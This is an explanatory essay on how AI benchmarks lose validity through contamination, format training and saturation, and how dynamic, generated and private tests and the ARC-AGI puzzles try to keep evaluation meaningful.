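# Dynamic benchmarks for frontier AI: fluid reasoning, visual reasoning, agentic coding and expert science

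## What is a benchmark, and why do fixed ones stop working?

A benchmark is a fixed procedure for giving an AI system tasks and scoring the results. Most current benchmarks test large language models, the text-predicting systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers publish the scores when they release a model, customers use them to choose between products, and people debating how close the field is to artificial general intelligence (AGI, a term with several competing definitions) cite them as evidence. All three groups assume that a higher score reflects more of the ability the test is supposed to measure. That assumption becomes less reliable over time when the tasks never change, and a new test now often stays useful for only months when applied to the most capable models.

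### From prompt to score

*Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (Chen, Chen et al., 2025) describes a fixed benchmark as a set of inputs, a set of expected outputs, and a function that compares a model's outputs with the expected ones. For example, Scale AI commissioned 1,250 new school arithmetic problems in 2024. In one of them, Lee has bought six shares at $40 each and wants to make a $24 profit, and the question is what price per share he must sell at. The expected output is 44.

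A harness, the software around a model during a test, builds the prompt and handles the reply. For these problems, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) used a harness that placed five example problems before the question, sent the whole text to the model, and took the last number in the response as the answer. The model gets the point if that number is 44, so a response that ends "he should sell at $44, up from $40" is marked wrong because its last number is 40. In *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a lecture on how testing practice has changed, Lambert cites a finding that a format mismatch can lower a model's score from 60% to nearly zero.

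The usual score is pass@1, the share of tasks that a model solves at the first attempt. Since most models pick each next word partly at random, the same model can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next, so careful testers run each task several times. If a model succeeds in $c$ of $n$ attempts at a task, the estimated chance that at least one of $k$ attempts would succeed is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

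which the tester then averages over all tasks. For $k=1$ the formula reduces to $c/n$. With three successes in ten attempts, pass@1 is 30%, while pass@5 is about 92%. Nothing about the model differs between those two numbers.

Many benchmarks also come with a human baseline, the measured performance of people on the same tasks. Zhang and colleagues gave 14 crowdworkers 15 minutes to solve as many problems as they could, and the workers solved 4.36 on average. The researchers used this average to compare the difficulty of two sets of problems, and it was good enough for that. It would be a poor baseline for a model's accuracy, because it mostly reflects how fast people work.

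A static benchmark keeps the same tasks after release. A dynamic benchmark has tasks that its makers refresh, regenerate or replace with harder versions according to a plan. *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026), for example, scores models on how well they predict recently published text, and its July 2026 edition holds 7,000 samples. Tan, Li and Shen concede that a model may still have seen copies of some of the text, and that this risk grows as each edition ages.

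Apart from how new they are, test sets differ in who can see them. Anyone can download a public set. Test makers keep a private set, also called a held-out set, away from model developers entirely. A semi-private set is unpublished, but the test maker sends its tasks to models through a developer's API, the interface by which outside software calls a model, so the developer could in principle store them. Scale's problems were semi-private because Zhang and colleagues had to send them to the companies whose models they tested. They thought it unlikely that the companies would train on the problems, but kept a few others out of the set altogether in case they were wrong.

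### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test tasks, answers or close copies in a model's training data. It can happen without bad intent, because developers train language models on text from the public web, which includes public benchmarks. Some copies are exact, and others differ only superficially. For example, a test item might begin with a line about being a helpful assistant and then ask for a Python function that checks whether a number is prime, while the training data contains the same request without the opening line. Chen and colleagues count both kinds as contamination, but note that people dispute the second.

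A developer can search its training data for overlap with test items. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a check that compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, first by matching exact strings, then by retrieving near-duplicates and assessing their meaning. Outsiders usually cannot do this, because most leading developers do not publish their training data. Some test makers put a unique marker string in their files so that developers can filter those files out of training data, but this works only if developers choose to do it.

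Zhang and colleagues instead built a new benchmark to match an existing one, GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school maths problems that OpenAI released in 2021 and that nearly every developer reported scores on. The new set, GSM1k, includes the problem about Lee and his shares. Human annotators wrote it without help from any language model. A second group solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem where the two answers differed. The researchers then checked whether the sets matched. When they showed people four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k and asked for the odd one out, people picked correctly 21.83% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Crowdworkers also found the two sets about equally hard, solving an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes and 4.36 from GSM1k.

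If a model does much better on GSM8K than on GSM1k, part of its GSM8K score probably comes from something other than arithmetic. The largest drop was 13% in the May 2024 version of the paper (8% in the current version), and the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at almost every model size. The strongest models at the time, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, showed hardly any gap. Phi-3 dropped by almost 10% but still solved more than 68% of the new problems, which it could not have seen, so a drop did not mean that a model was merely reciting.

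These results concern the scores of models from early 2024. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) is the most careful study so far of whether contamination also changes which model comes first. It compares a model's accuracy on the original wording of an item with its accuracy on a paraphrase. A model that has memorized the item should do better on the original, while one that has the skill should do about equally well on both, after adjusting for the paraphrase being slightly harder or easier for all models.

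They first tried this on small models that other researchers had contaminated on purpose. Leaking the test set produced a gap of about 19 percentage points, and training on legitimate practice material produced none. Then they applied it to 47 publicly released models on four well-known tests. The ranking by original items and the ranking by paraphrases had a correlation of 0.997, where 1 would mean the same order, and no model moved by more than three places. Of 188 combinations of model and benchmark, 3 showed a model with a clear private advantage. (One of the deliberately contaminated models, for comparison, fell 17 places on GSM8K when the scoring switched to paraphrases.)

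Xiao and Cheng do not dispute earlier reports that contamination adds anywhere from a few points to twenty, but they argue that it adds about the same amount to every model's score. This is reassuring for someone choosing between two models, but much less so for someone who wants to know what models can do, because the method cannot detect contamination that all models share. The models tested are also old (Llama 2 and 3, Qwen1.5 and their contemporaries), and Xiao and Cheng concede that reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training behind today's reasoning models, can hide memorization from tests like theirs. Nobody outside the companies that build current frontier models can say with confidence how much contamination inflates those models' scores.

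In principle, the remedy is simply to set tasks that the model cannot have seen, because they are new or unpublished.

### Training for the format

Fresh tasks do not stop developers from training for the type of question a benchmark uses. A developer who knows that models will face lettered multiple-choice questions can train on many other multiple-choice questions, which will raise the score even if no test items leak. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) treat this as more or less unavoidable and do not regard it as cheating. It is closer to a pupil working through practice papers, but it makes comparisons between models unreliable.

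The researchers split 56 models into those from before and after November 2023, around when developers began to describe training on material relevant to benchmarks in their technical reports. At equal training compute (the amount of calculation used in training), the newer models led by 7 points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and by 19 points on GSM8K. The lead disappeared when the researchers gave every model the same extra training on material of the relevant type.

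Memorized questions could in theory produce the same pattern, so another of their experiments is more informative. On two other tests, ARC (school science questions, unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles) and HellaSwag (common sense), newer models at first had no visible advantage. In the standard version of these tests, the harness checks which full answer the model rates as most probable, so the model never has to choose a letter. When the researchers recast the same questions as lettered multiple choice, newer models scored higher than older ones.

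Model rankings on MMLU and GSM8K also shifted noticeably after the extra training. I think this is compatible with the stable rankings that Xiao and Cheng found, because paraphrasing a multiple-choice question doesn't change its format. Models would therefore keep any advantage they had from practicing that format.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose giving every model the same practice before the test. This requires considerable computing, suitable practice material, and a way to train the model further, and outside testers often have no way to train the leading commercial systems. The alternative is to change the kind of task, since new questions in the old format would still favour the models that had practised it more.

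### Saturation

A test can be free of leaks and of format practice and still stop being useful, because the models get good at it. Saturation is the point at which top scores are so near the ceiling that the test no longer separates models. How near is too near depends on the number of questions. For a score $s$ on $n$ questions, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the score, is

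$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

With 200 questions and a score of 95%, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points. If two models score 94% and 96%, the standard error of the difference combines both errors and is about 2.2 points. Their 2-point gap is therefore too small to be statistically significant at the usual 95% confidence level, which would require a gap of more than 4.3 points.

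Comparing the models question by question is more sensitive, since both answered the same questions, but it still doesn't separate them. They got 188 and 192 answers right. Even if the higher-scoring model solved everything the other did plus four more, four disagreements would all favor the same model by chance one time in eight, as often as four coin tosses all land alike. By the simple formula, separating the two models would take about 900 questions. Scores also vary when the questions stay the same. Lambert reports that repeated runs of one model on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, varied with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points.

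The highest score a model can get by answering correctly is often below 100%, because answer keys contain mistakes. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) cites error rates of 5% for GSM8K and 6.5% for MMLU. If 5% of a test's answer key is wrong, a model that scores 95% may have answered every question correctly, and a model that scores higher has given some of the same wrong answers as the key.

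Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text benchmarks and classed 29 as highly saturated. The exact count depends heavily on how their index treats test size. To stop very large tests from dominating, the index uses the square root of the number of questions, so a 200-question test counts as if it had about 14. When they used the actual number instead, the order of the benchmarks stayed similar, but only 18.3% remained in the same saturation band. The finding that larger tests take longer to saturate seems more reliable, and it fits the arithmetic above.

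They also found that benchmarks with private test data were no less saturated than public ones. Only 4 of the 60 were private, so the evidence is weak, but the result is what one would expect. Keeping test data private stops a model from memorizing the answers, but a model that can work them out will still score well. Test makers can counter saturation with harder tasks or many more of them. Sometimes no remedy is needed, because the models have mastered the skill the test was meant to measure.

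### Four abilities

Psychologists distinguish fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems with little prior knowledge, from crystallized intelligence, which is acquired knowledge and skill. A language model can solve a puzzle by recall once the solution is in its training data, even if the puzzle required fluid reasoning when it was new. Contamination and practice therefore damage tests of fluid reasoning more than any other kind of test. These tests have to assume very little knowledge, and their makers have to keep inventing problems that models haven't practiced.

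Makers of visual reasoning tests have to ensure that the wording of a question doesn't give the answer away. Otherwise, a model can score well without using the picture.

In agentic coding, a model reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. There are usually many correct ways to change a program, so the result can't be graded by comparing it with a single stored answer. The checker has to run the code, and a badly written checker can fail good work or pass bad work.

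Expert science is closer to the crystallized end. Having read the textbooks isn't an unfair advantage, because the test is partly meant to measure knowledge of the field. These tests are limited by how few people can tell whether an answer is right, and a task that requires combining findings from many papers into something new may have no answer key.

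## How are tests kept current as models improve?

Test makers can get unseen tasks by collecting recent material, generating them with a program, or having a language model rewrite old ones. They can also draw gradually on a large secret stock of tasks, or ask people to write harder ones. All of these methods have been tried, sometimes in combination, and each can make scores misleading in a different way.

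### Questions newer than the model

The simplest method is to use questions written after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its developer stopped collecting training text. LiveBench, a general test of language models released in 2024, works this way. According to Chen and colleagues, it draws on recent sources, such as mathematics competitions from the past 12 months, and adds or updates questions every few months. AntiLeak-Bench does something similar with facts that became known only after the cutoff, and LiveCodeBench with problems from programming contests.

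Competitions are a convenient source because the organizers have already written the questions and worked out the answers. Someone still has to collect and format them for every round, which Chen and colleagues list as one of the method's limits. They add that makers of live tests often neglect to verify the questions.

A recent date doesn't guarantee new content either. Contest organizers reuse problems, so last month's contest may include one that has been online for years. Tan and colleagues, who test models on newly published text, conclude from earlier studies that recent publication alone does not make a test clean. They didn't measure this themselves, but it makes sense, since news reports repeat background from earlier reports and programmers paste old code into new projects. A careful test maker would therefore check each question's date and also search for older copies.

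Whether a question is new also depends on the model. A question from a March contest is new to a model whose training data ends in January, but a model with data up to June may have the question in its training data, along with three months of online discussion. If both models appear in one ranking, the model with the later cutoff may have an advantage unrelated to ability. The test maker can restrict the comparison to questions newer than both cutoffs, but this leaves fewer questions and relies on the cutoff dates that developers report.

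ForecastBench avoids most of these difficulties by asking about events that haven't happened yet, so no training set can contain the answers. New questions come every day from sources such as prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Forecasts can't be scored until the events happen, and a model's forecasting score is weak evidence of whether it can, for example, write a proof.

### Questions generated by a program

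DyVal, a test of reasoning, uses a program to write its questions. The program builds a random directed acyclic graph, a set of points joined by one-way arrows that never loop back. Some points hold numbers, and the others hold operations on the values that feed into them. The program then turns the graph into sentences using fixed rules, and the model has to work out the value of the final point. A very small graph might produce the question "a is 4, b is 7 and c is 3; d is the sum of a and b; e is d times c; what is e?" The answer is 33. The test maker makes the questions harder by adding points and arrows.

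Because the program builds the problem, it can also calculate the answer, so nobody has to write an answer key. Other generators also calculate their own answers. GSM-Symbolic turns school maths problems into templates and fills in the names and numbers at random. S3Eval creates random database tables and has the model predict what a random query would return. NPHardEval generates computer science problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities. BeyondBench, a more recent system, generates its reasoning problems by algorithm instead of storing a fixed list.

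The method's weakness is that a fixed set of rules produces a fairly narrow range of questions. If the rules are public, a developer can also run the generator and train on its output, which Chen and colleagues call in-distribution contamination. A model that had practiced on a million DyVal graphs might solve the next thousand without having seen any of them before. Its score would show that it can evaluate such graphs, but it would be poor evidence about reasoning in general, which DyVal is meant to measure.

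### How likely is a repeat?

A generator can also repeat itself. Suppose that it can produce $N$ different questions, all equally likely, and that a model saw $n$ of its outputs, drawn at random, during training. A fresh question differs from any one of those outputs with probability $1 - 1/N$, and from all of them with probability $(1 - 1/N)^n$. The probability that the model has already seen it is therefore

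$$P(\text{seen}) = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)^{n} \approx 1 - e^{-n/N}$$

If a generator has 10,000 possible questions and a model was trained on 5,000 of its outputs, the probability that a newly generated question was in the training data is about 39%. With 50,000 outputs, the probability is about 99%. The approximation on the right depends only on the ratio of $n$ to $N$, so keeping the risk below 1% requires about a hundred times as many possible questions as the number of outputs used in training.

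A template can easily generate questions that a model is unlikely to have seen word for word, but many of them may require the same calculation. For example, a template with 20 possible names and three numbers from 1 to 100 has 20 million variants. If a model was trained on a million variants drawn at random, the chance that a newly generated question was among them is only about 5%. But changing the name doesn't change the arithmetic. If we count only the numbers, there are a million variants, and the chance that the model has seen the same calculation in training rises to about 63%. Claims about how many questions a generator can produce should therefore include some account of how many differ in ways that matter.

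Chen and colleagues measure repetition slightly differently. Their collision rate compares two independently generated versions of a test, $\mathcal{D}_i$ and $\mathcal{D}_j$, and asks what share of tasks they have in common:

$$\text{Collision rate} = \mathbb{E}_{i \neq j}\left[\frac{|\mathcal{D}_i \cap \mathcal{D}_j|}{|\mathcal{D}|}\right]$$

Here $|\mathcal{D}|$ is the size of the original test. If every version has 500 different tasks drawn from the same 10,000, two versions will share 25 on average, so the collision rate is 5%. They also measure the average number of new versions needed for every task in an existing version to reappear. Both measures count only exact repeats, so neither would detect that a developer had trained on very similar questions.

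### Rewriting by language model

A language model can produce more varied questions than a template. Auto-Dataset prompts a model to write two kinds of new question from each existing question. One kind keeps the original's style and essential knowledge. The other asks about related material at a different difficulty, for example by asking the tested model to apply a fact instead of recalling it. ITD runs a contamination detector over an existing test, then has a language model rewrite only the flagged questions, with instructions to keep them equally hard.

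Some tests use a language model as an interviewer. In LLM-as-an-Interviewer, the interviewing model paraphrases a question from an existing test, then gives feedback on the reply or asks a follow-up. Memorizing the original answer helps less because the follow-ups depend on the tested model's replies. But scores then also depend on the interviewer, which may give two models follow-ups of different difficulty and often grades the answers too.

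Checking the quality of the new questions is also hard. LatestEval uses language models to write reading-comprehension questions about fresh material from sources such as the BBC. People checked a sample and found that about 10% of the questions didn't match the text or had no answer in it. That is worse than the error rates reported for the static tests GSM8K and MMLU. An error rate that high makes small differences between strong models meaningless. People can filter out the bad questions, but this takes up time that the language model was meant to save.

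### Large stocks and single-use tests

LLMEval-Fair has a private bank of 220,000 questions and draws a fresh sample for each test, so a leak of one sample exposes only a small part of the bank. If each test used 1,000 questions, for example, two tests would share four or five questions on average. About 20% of the bank would have been used after 50 tests, and half after roughly 150.

Drawing a new sample of questions for each model makes scores harder to compare, because one model may get an easier sample. If both models would score 70% in the long run, the standard error of the difference is about 2 percentage points with 1,000 questions each, so a gap of less than 4 points could easily be luck. Giving both models the same sample would remove most of that noise, but the questions might leak during the first model's test and no longer be fresh for the second. A large question bank also gives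 no more protection against saturation than any other private set.

Every six months, ArxivRoll makes a new test from recently posted research papers and uses it once. This is safer than adding a few questions to an old test because nothing carries over from the previous edition. However, new papers still repeat old material. And because the editions share no questions, a higher score on a later edition could mean either that models improved or that the papers were easier.

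### Writing tasks that models fail

The methods described so far all replace tasks with others of roughly the same kind. Dynabench, a 2021 platform, instead tried to keep pace with models by having people write questions that current models got wrong. The answers then became material for the next round, in which people had to find new weaknesses. This approach is appealing because the difficulty rises automatically as models improve.

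When test makers keep only the questions that a particular model fails, the test is biased against that model. For example, if two equally good models each fail a random 20% of questions, and the test keeps only the questions that the first model fails, the first model scores 0% and the second scores 80%. In reality, similar models fail many of the same questions, so the gap would be smaller, but the bias would remain. Such a test is better for finding a model's weaknesses than for ranking it against others.

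Planned harder versions avoid this by targeting a type of ability instead of a particular model. ARC Prize, a nonprofit foundation that runs the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, intends to release a new version about once a year. According to its testing policy, this shifts attention to new tasks as older ones become more exposed.

A yearly schedule may already be too slow. In early July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 held the ARC-AGI-3 record at 7.78%. Less than eight weeks later, ARC Prize's *Results*, the foundation's table of scores, lists GPT-6 at 99.95%. ARC Prize may test models on ARC-AGI-3 with either of two harnesses, so some of the increase may come from the harness rather than the model. But if scores can rise this quickly, the test will spend much of the year saturated.

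A new version also encourages developers to train models for its format. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in late July, nearly four times the previous record. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* pointed out that Anthropic developed the model after the format became public.

Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much Opus 5 was trained on similar puzzles, and the evidence that it was is suggestive at best. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor on Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. It did worse than its predecessor on a Witness game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one weak game could be an isolated case and that the results didn't rule out a broader improvement in reasoning. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had made broader gains on Witness, though they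 were far smaller than its gains on ARC-AGI-3.

### How to judge a dynamic test

Chen and colleagues complain that the field has no agreed standard for judging these methods, and they propose six criteria. Besides collision, the most important is correctness. A test maker can estimate it by giving a sample of questions to an expert and checking how often the expert's answers match the answer key. They write this as

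$$\text{Correctness} = \mathbb{E}_{i}\left[\mathcal{S}\big(\mathcal{Y}_i, \mathcal{G}(\mathcal{X}_i)\big)\right]$$

where $\mathcal{X}_i$ and $\mathcal{Y}_i$ are the questions and stored answers in version $i$, $\mathcal{G}$ is a source of true answers such as an expert, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the function that compares the two. By this measure, a test like LatestEval would get about 90% at best.

Scalability is the amount of test material a method produces per unit of cost, relative to the amount it started with. A method that turns 100 questions into 1,000 for \$50 produces ten times the original amount, so its scalability is 0.2 per dollar. Interpretability means that people can follow how the method made a question. This matters because a person who has checked a rule once doesn't need to check every question it produces, whereas a language model's rewriting may go wrong in a new way each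 time.

The last two criteria are stable complexity and diversity. A stable method produces versions of equal difficulty, which Chen and colleagues express as low variance in some measure of complexity. Without stability, a lower score on a new version could mean either that the old version had leaked or that the new one is harder. A diverse method produces questions that differ from those in the original test and in other versions. The two goals partly conflict, because the easiest way to keep difficulty constant is to change very little. Stability is also hard to check, because most available measures of complexity work in only one domain. The size of a DyVal graph is a reasonable guide to a question's difficulty, but history questions have no equivalent measure.

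Chen and colleagues rated 22 existing dynamic tests and found that none fully satisfied all six criteria. DyVal met each criterion at least partly, while LiveBench received no credit for scalability, collision, stability or diversity. All seven tests that rely on language models to write questions failed on interpretability. These ratings are the researchers' own judgments, not measurements, and they favor tests that a program can generate. None of the criteria covers whether a test measures anything worth knowing, so the ratings don't reflect that LiveBench's contest problems may well be closer to work people care about than DyVal's graphs are.

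### The limits of private sets

Many test makers add new tasks and keep some tasks secret. The ARC Prize Foundation publishes record scores only for its semi-private and private sets. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on its competition, explains that this is meant to reduce the risk of contamination and overfitting (tuning a system so closely to known tasks that it does worse on others).

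Keeping a test private makes its results harder to check. Researchers could count the errors in GSM8K and MMLU because anyone can read those tests. Outsiders will probably never find out if a private test has the same proportion of wrong answers, and they can't study what kinds of mistakes a model makes on it. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) objects to private tests for this reason.

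ARC Prize tries to make up for this by publishing its testing code and the models' outputs on public tasks, naming its donors, and having a panel of three academics review its methods. But the panel doesn't check individual results, and the donors include AI companies whose models ARC Prize tests. Its policy is to give donors no special access to unpublished tasks, but outsiders still have to take much of the process on trust.

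The other problem is that commercial models receive the tasks through the company's API, which makes the set only semi-private. ARC Prize requires each provider to agree to keep no record of the tasks. It also turns off web search during tests, since a model's search queries could expose the tasks online. It acknowledges that some tasks may still leak over time.

To detect leaks, the foundation compares scores on its public and semi-private tasks. Models may do better on the public tasks because developers can train on them. If scores on the semi-private tasks start to catch up, those tasks may have leaked too. The check is less useful when a model can solve nearly every task, because the gap then closes even without a leak. On ARC-AGI-1, many models now score 98.5%, which leaves hardly any room for a gap.

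These agreements became an issue in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the public version of its Claude Mythos 5 model with added safeguards. All users had to accept that Anthropic would keep their prompts and the model's outputs for 30 days. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on those terms. It said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. ARC Prize would have had no way of knowing what happened to its tasks during the 30 days, and a single leak would have compromised them for testing every later model. Nothing suggests, however, that Anthropic planned to train on the stored prompts.

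ARC Prize eventually published scores for Claude Fable 5. By November 2026, its table listed the model at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2, with no score for ARC-AGI-3. The table doesn't include the date or terms of the tests. The foundation's policy requires zero data retention from every provider, so Anthropic most likely agreed to an exception or changed its terms, but neither the table nor the policy confirms this. Many other models also lack an ARC-AGI-3 score, so its absence isn't strong evidence of a continuing dispute. In July, The Decoder cited ARC Prize in reporting that "Fable-class" models had reached around 20% on ARC-AGI-3, but it didn't specify which tasks were used. Retention would not have mattered if they were the public ones.

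When testers used Fable 5 through the API, Anthropic's filters blocked many questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Testers could either count these as failures or let the older Claude Opus 4.8 answer them. Vals AI, a company that tests models, did both. On the science test GPQA Diamond, the score was 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions and 55.56% when they counted as failures, so neither score cleanly measures what Fable 5 knows about science.

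Cryptography might eventually make private testing less dependent on trust. Chen and colleagues describe TRUCE, which uses protected hardware and secure multi-party computation, a way for two parties to compute a result without showing each other their data. A company could then have its model tested without revealing it to the test maker or seeing the questions. The main obstacle is the extra computation, which would be considerable for a large model.

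### Should tests keep changing?

Rossiello and Subramaniam regard the weaknesses of static tests as structural. If so, better filtering of training data would not be enough to fix them. Chen and colleagues similarly argue that contamination becomes more likely as training sets grow, and they write its probability as proportional to the size of the training data divided by the size of the test. They do not derive this formula. Dividing by the size of the test is odd, because a longer test has more questions that could leak. The link to training data size is more plausible, because larger training sets include more of the public web.

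Al-Lawati and colleagues agree that contamination is widespread, and note that people quickly copy new tests into forums and other datasets, where a developer's filters may miss them. They cite GPT-3's developers, who flagged more than 90% of the examples in some benchmarks, and an audit that found contamination in over 16% of MMLU for Llama 2. These figures measure overlap with the training data, and Xiao and Cheng's stable rankings suggest that overlap needn't change which model comes first.

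However, they don't think constant refreshing is the answer. It takes a lot of effort and, in their words, "complicates longitudinal comparisons", meaning comparisons of models over time. For example, if a model scores 70% on the January edition of a test and its successor scores 75% on the July edition, with 300 new questions each time, the standard error of the difference is about 3.6 points. Even if the editions are equally difficult, the improvement would have to exceed 7 points to be statistically significant. If July's questions are slightly easier, that may explain some or all of the improvement.

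Evaluators can retest the older model on the July edition, so that both models face the same questions and the January score no longer matters for the comparison. Refreshing a test therefore makes comparisons over time more expensive but still possible, and Al-Lawati and colleagues do not claim otherwise. Retesting does require the older model to remain available, and Anthropic had already withdrawn Claude Fable 5 by the time *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* appeared.

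Al-Lawati and colleagues would prefer a fixed test that models can't learn from. When a language model reads a question, it turns the text into a large set of internal numbers, which it uses to write the answer. Because a model needs the text for training but only the numbers to answer, the researchers propose publishing the numbers and the expected answer without the question. Test makers would produce the numbers with one widely used model, and developers of other models would convert them for their own. The proposal relies on earlier findings that different networks develop similar internal representations, so a fairly simple conversion can sometimes translate between them.

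This method works only if recovering the question from the numbers is impractical, a model answers about as well from the numbers as from the text, and the conversion between models is accurate. The last two conditions are uncertain, and any loss in conversion would look like a lack of ability and would probably affect some models more than others. Preventing recovery of the question seems harder still, because a model that has enough information to answer a question can usually repeat it too, so a developer might recover the whole test just by asking. Outside testers also could not use the method on most commercial models, because an API normally accepts text and does not let them load internal numbers. For now, anyone who wants a trustworthy score from a frontier model still needs new questions.

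## How do grid puzzles test reasoning on unfamiliar problems?

The ARC-AGI puzzles are the best-known attempt to give AI systems problems they can't have prepared for. François Chollet, then at Google, published the first set, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. A harder set in the same format, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025. (ARC-AGI-3, from 2026, uses interactive games instead.) The best models now solve nearly all of the first set and about nine in ten puzzles in the second. Whether this shows fluid reasoning depends on how unfamiliar the puzzles still were to those models, which is much harder to establish than the scores.

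### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) objects to judging intelligence by skill at particular tasks. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must be good at learning and can probably learn other things too. A chess program, however, may owe its skill to its programmers' knowledge or to an enormous number of practice games. Chollet argues that with enough of either, a developer can bring a system to any level of skill at a task without making it better at anything else.

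He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills across a range of tasks. The calculation takes account of the system's priors (what it knows at the start), its experience (how much practice it gets) and the generalization difficulty (how far the test differs from the practice). Leaving out the weights that he gives to different tasks, his formula has roughly this form:

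$$\text{intelligence} \approx \text{average over tasks of } \frac{\text{skill reached} \times \text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Suppose two people with the same background learn a new card game. One plays well after 20 games and the other needs 200. By this definition the first has shown more intelligence, even if they end up equally good.

Chollet defines these quantities using algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given piece of data. No general method exists for finding the shortest program, so nobody can calculate a model's intelligence this way. The formula is more useful as a guide to designing tests. A good test should assume little prior knowledge and state what it assumes, allow little practice, and use tasks that neither the system nor its developer has seen.

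Chollet doesn't claim this is the only valid definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a paper written as a dialogue, describes efficient learning as one manifestation of intelligence but questions whether it covers everything people mean by the word.

### A puzzle in words

Each ARC puzzle usually shows about three pairs of colored grids. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The solver then gets a new input and has to produce the whole output, including its size.

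In a simplified version of one of Chollet's examples, each grid has a red square and a blue square. In the first input, red is in row 1 and blue is in row 6 of the same column. In the output, red is in row 5, so the rule might be "move red down four rows". In the second pair, red starts in column 2, with blue in column 9 of the same row, and ends up in column 8. This rules out the first guess, but "move red towards blue until they touch" fits both pairs. If the test input has red in row 9 and blue in row 3 of the same column, red belongs in row 4 of the output.

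An answer with one wrong cell gets no credit, but solvers now have two attempts (three in the original version). A language model normally receives the grids as rows of digits, where each digit stands for a color.

The puzzles use no words or real-world facts. They assume only what Chollet calls Core Knowledge priors, such as the ideas that objects persist and can touch, some things pursue goals, small numbers can be added and compared, and shapes can be symmetrical or inside one another. Children have these ideas very early, so assuming them should be fair to both people and machines, although Chollet concedes that psychologists haven't settled which knowledge is innate.

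He also made most of the puzzles by hand to avoid the weaknesses of program-generated questions. Each puzzle gives a system about three examples to practice on, but the format can't limit practice before the test, and much of the later argument is about that earlier practice.

### From program search to reasoning models

Program search was the first method to make progress. A programmer writes a library of simple grid operations, such as rotating a shape or filling an enclosed area, and the computer tries combinations until one turns every example input into its matching output. It then runs that combination on the test input. The winner of the 2020 contest solved 20% of the private puzzles this way, while no entry based on neural networks got above 1%.

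With 100 operations, there are 100 million possible four-step programs and a trillion six-step ones, so searching through them can't solve a puzzle with a long rule. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that the record had risen only to 33% four years later. The language model GPT-3 had scored 0% on the public puzzles, and even GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, got 5% on the semi-private set when it answered directly. Ryan Greenblatt reached 43% by using GPT-4o in a search. He had it write thousands of Python programs for each puzzle, kept the most promising, and asked it to fix their mistakes.

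Test-time training took the private-set record above 50% later that year. A model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) normally stay fixed after the developer trains it, but test-time training adjusts them during the test. For each puzzle, the system makes extra practice material from the example pairs, for instance by rotating the grids or swapping colors, and briefly trains the model on it before the model predicts the answer. A team called the ARChitects won the 2024 contest with 53.5%. Another team, MindsAI, scored 55.5% but couldn't claim a prize because it didn't publish its code. No system that predicted the output grid directly with fixed weights had scored above 11%.

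Next came reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, so they can try a rule, notice that it fails on the second example and try another. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on the semi-private puzzles at an estimated cost of \$200 per puzzle, and 88% at about \$20,000. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 82 approaches, puts the cost at \$4,500. The version of o3 that OpenAI later released scored 53% at its medium setting. The survey reports that by February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored above 96% at \$7.17 per puzzle.

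### What ARC-AGI-2 changed

ARC-AGI-1 had problems besides its high scores. Together, the 2020 contestants solved 49% of the private puzzles, mostly with variants of brute-force search, so about half the test may have rewarded computing power more than abstraction. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) also estimate in *ARC-AGI-2* that four contests disclosed about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private puzzles. Contestants who see whether each change raises their score can gradually tune a system to the puzzles without seeing them.

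The ARC-AGI-2 puzzles combine more ideas than those of ARC-AGI-1. In one, the solver has to crop the grid to a framed area, resize the colored shapes and fit them into matching holes. In another, the solver has to stack shapes at the side of the grid indicated by a cue, such as the color of their outline. Some puzzles include a key, such as rectangles whose number of holes shows which color to give other shapes. In others, each step depends on the result of the previous one. Rules like these require longer programs, which makes blind search much less practical. The ARChitects' 2024 system scored 56% on the semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and 2.5% on those of ARC-AGI-2.

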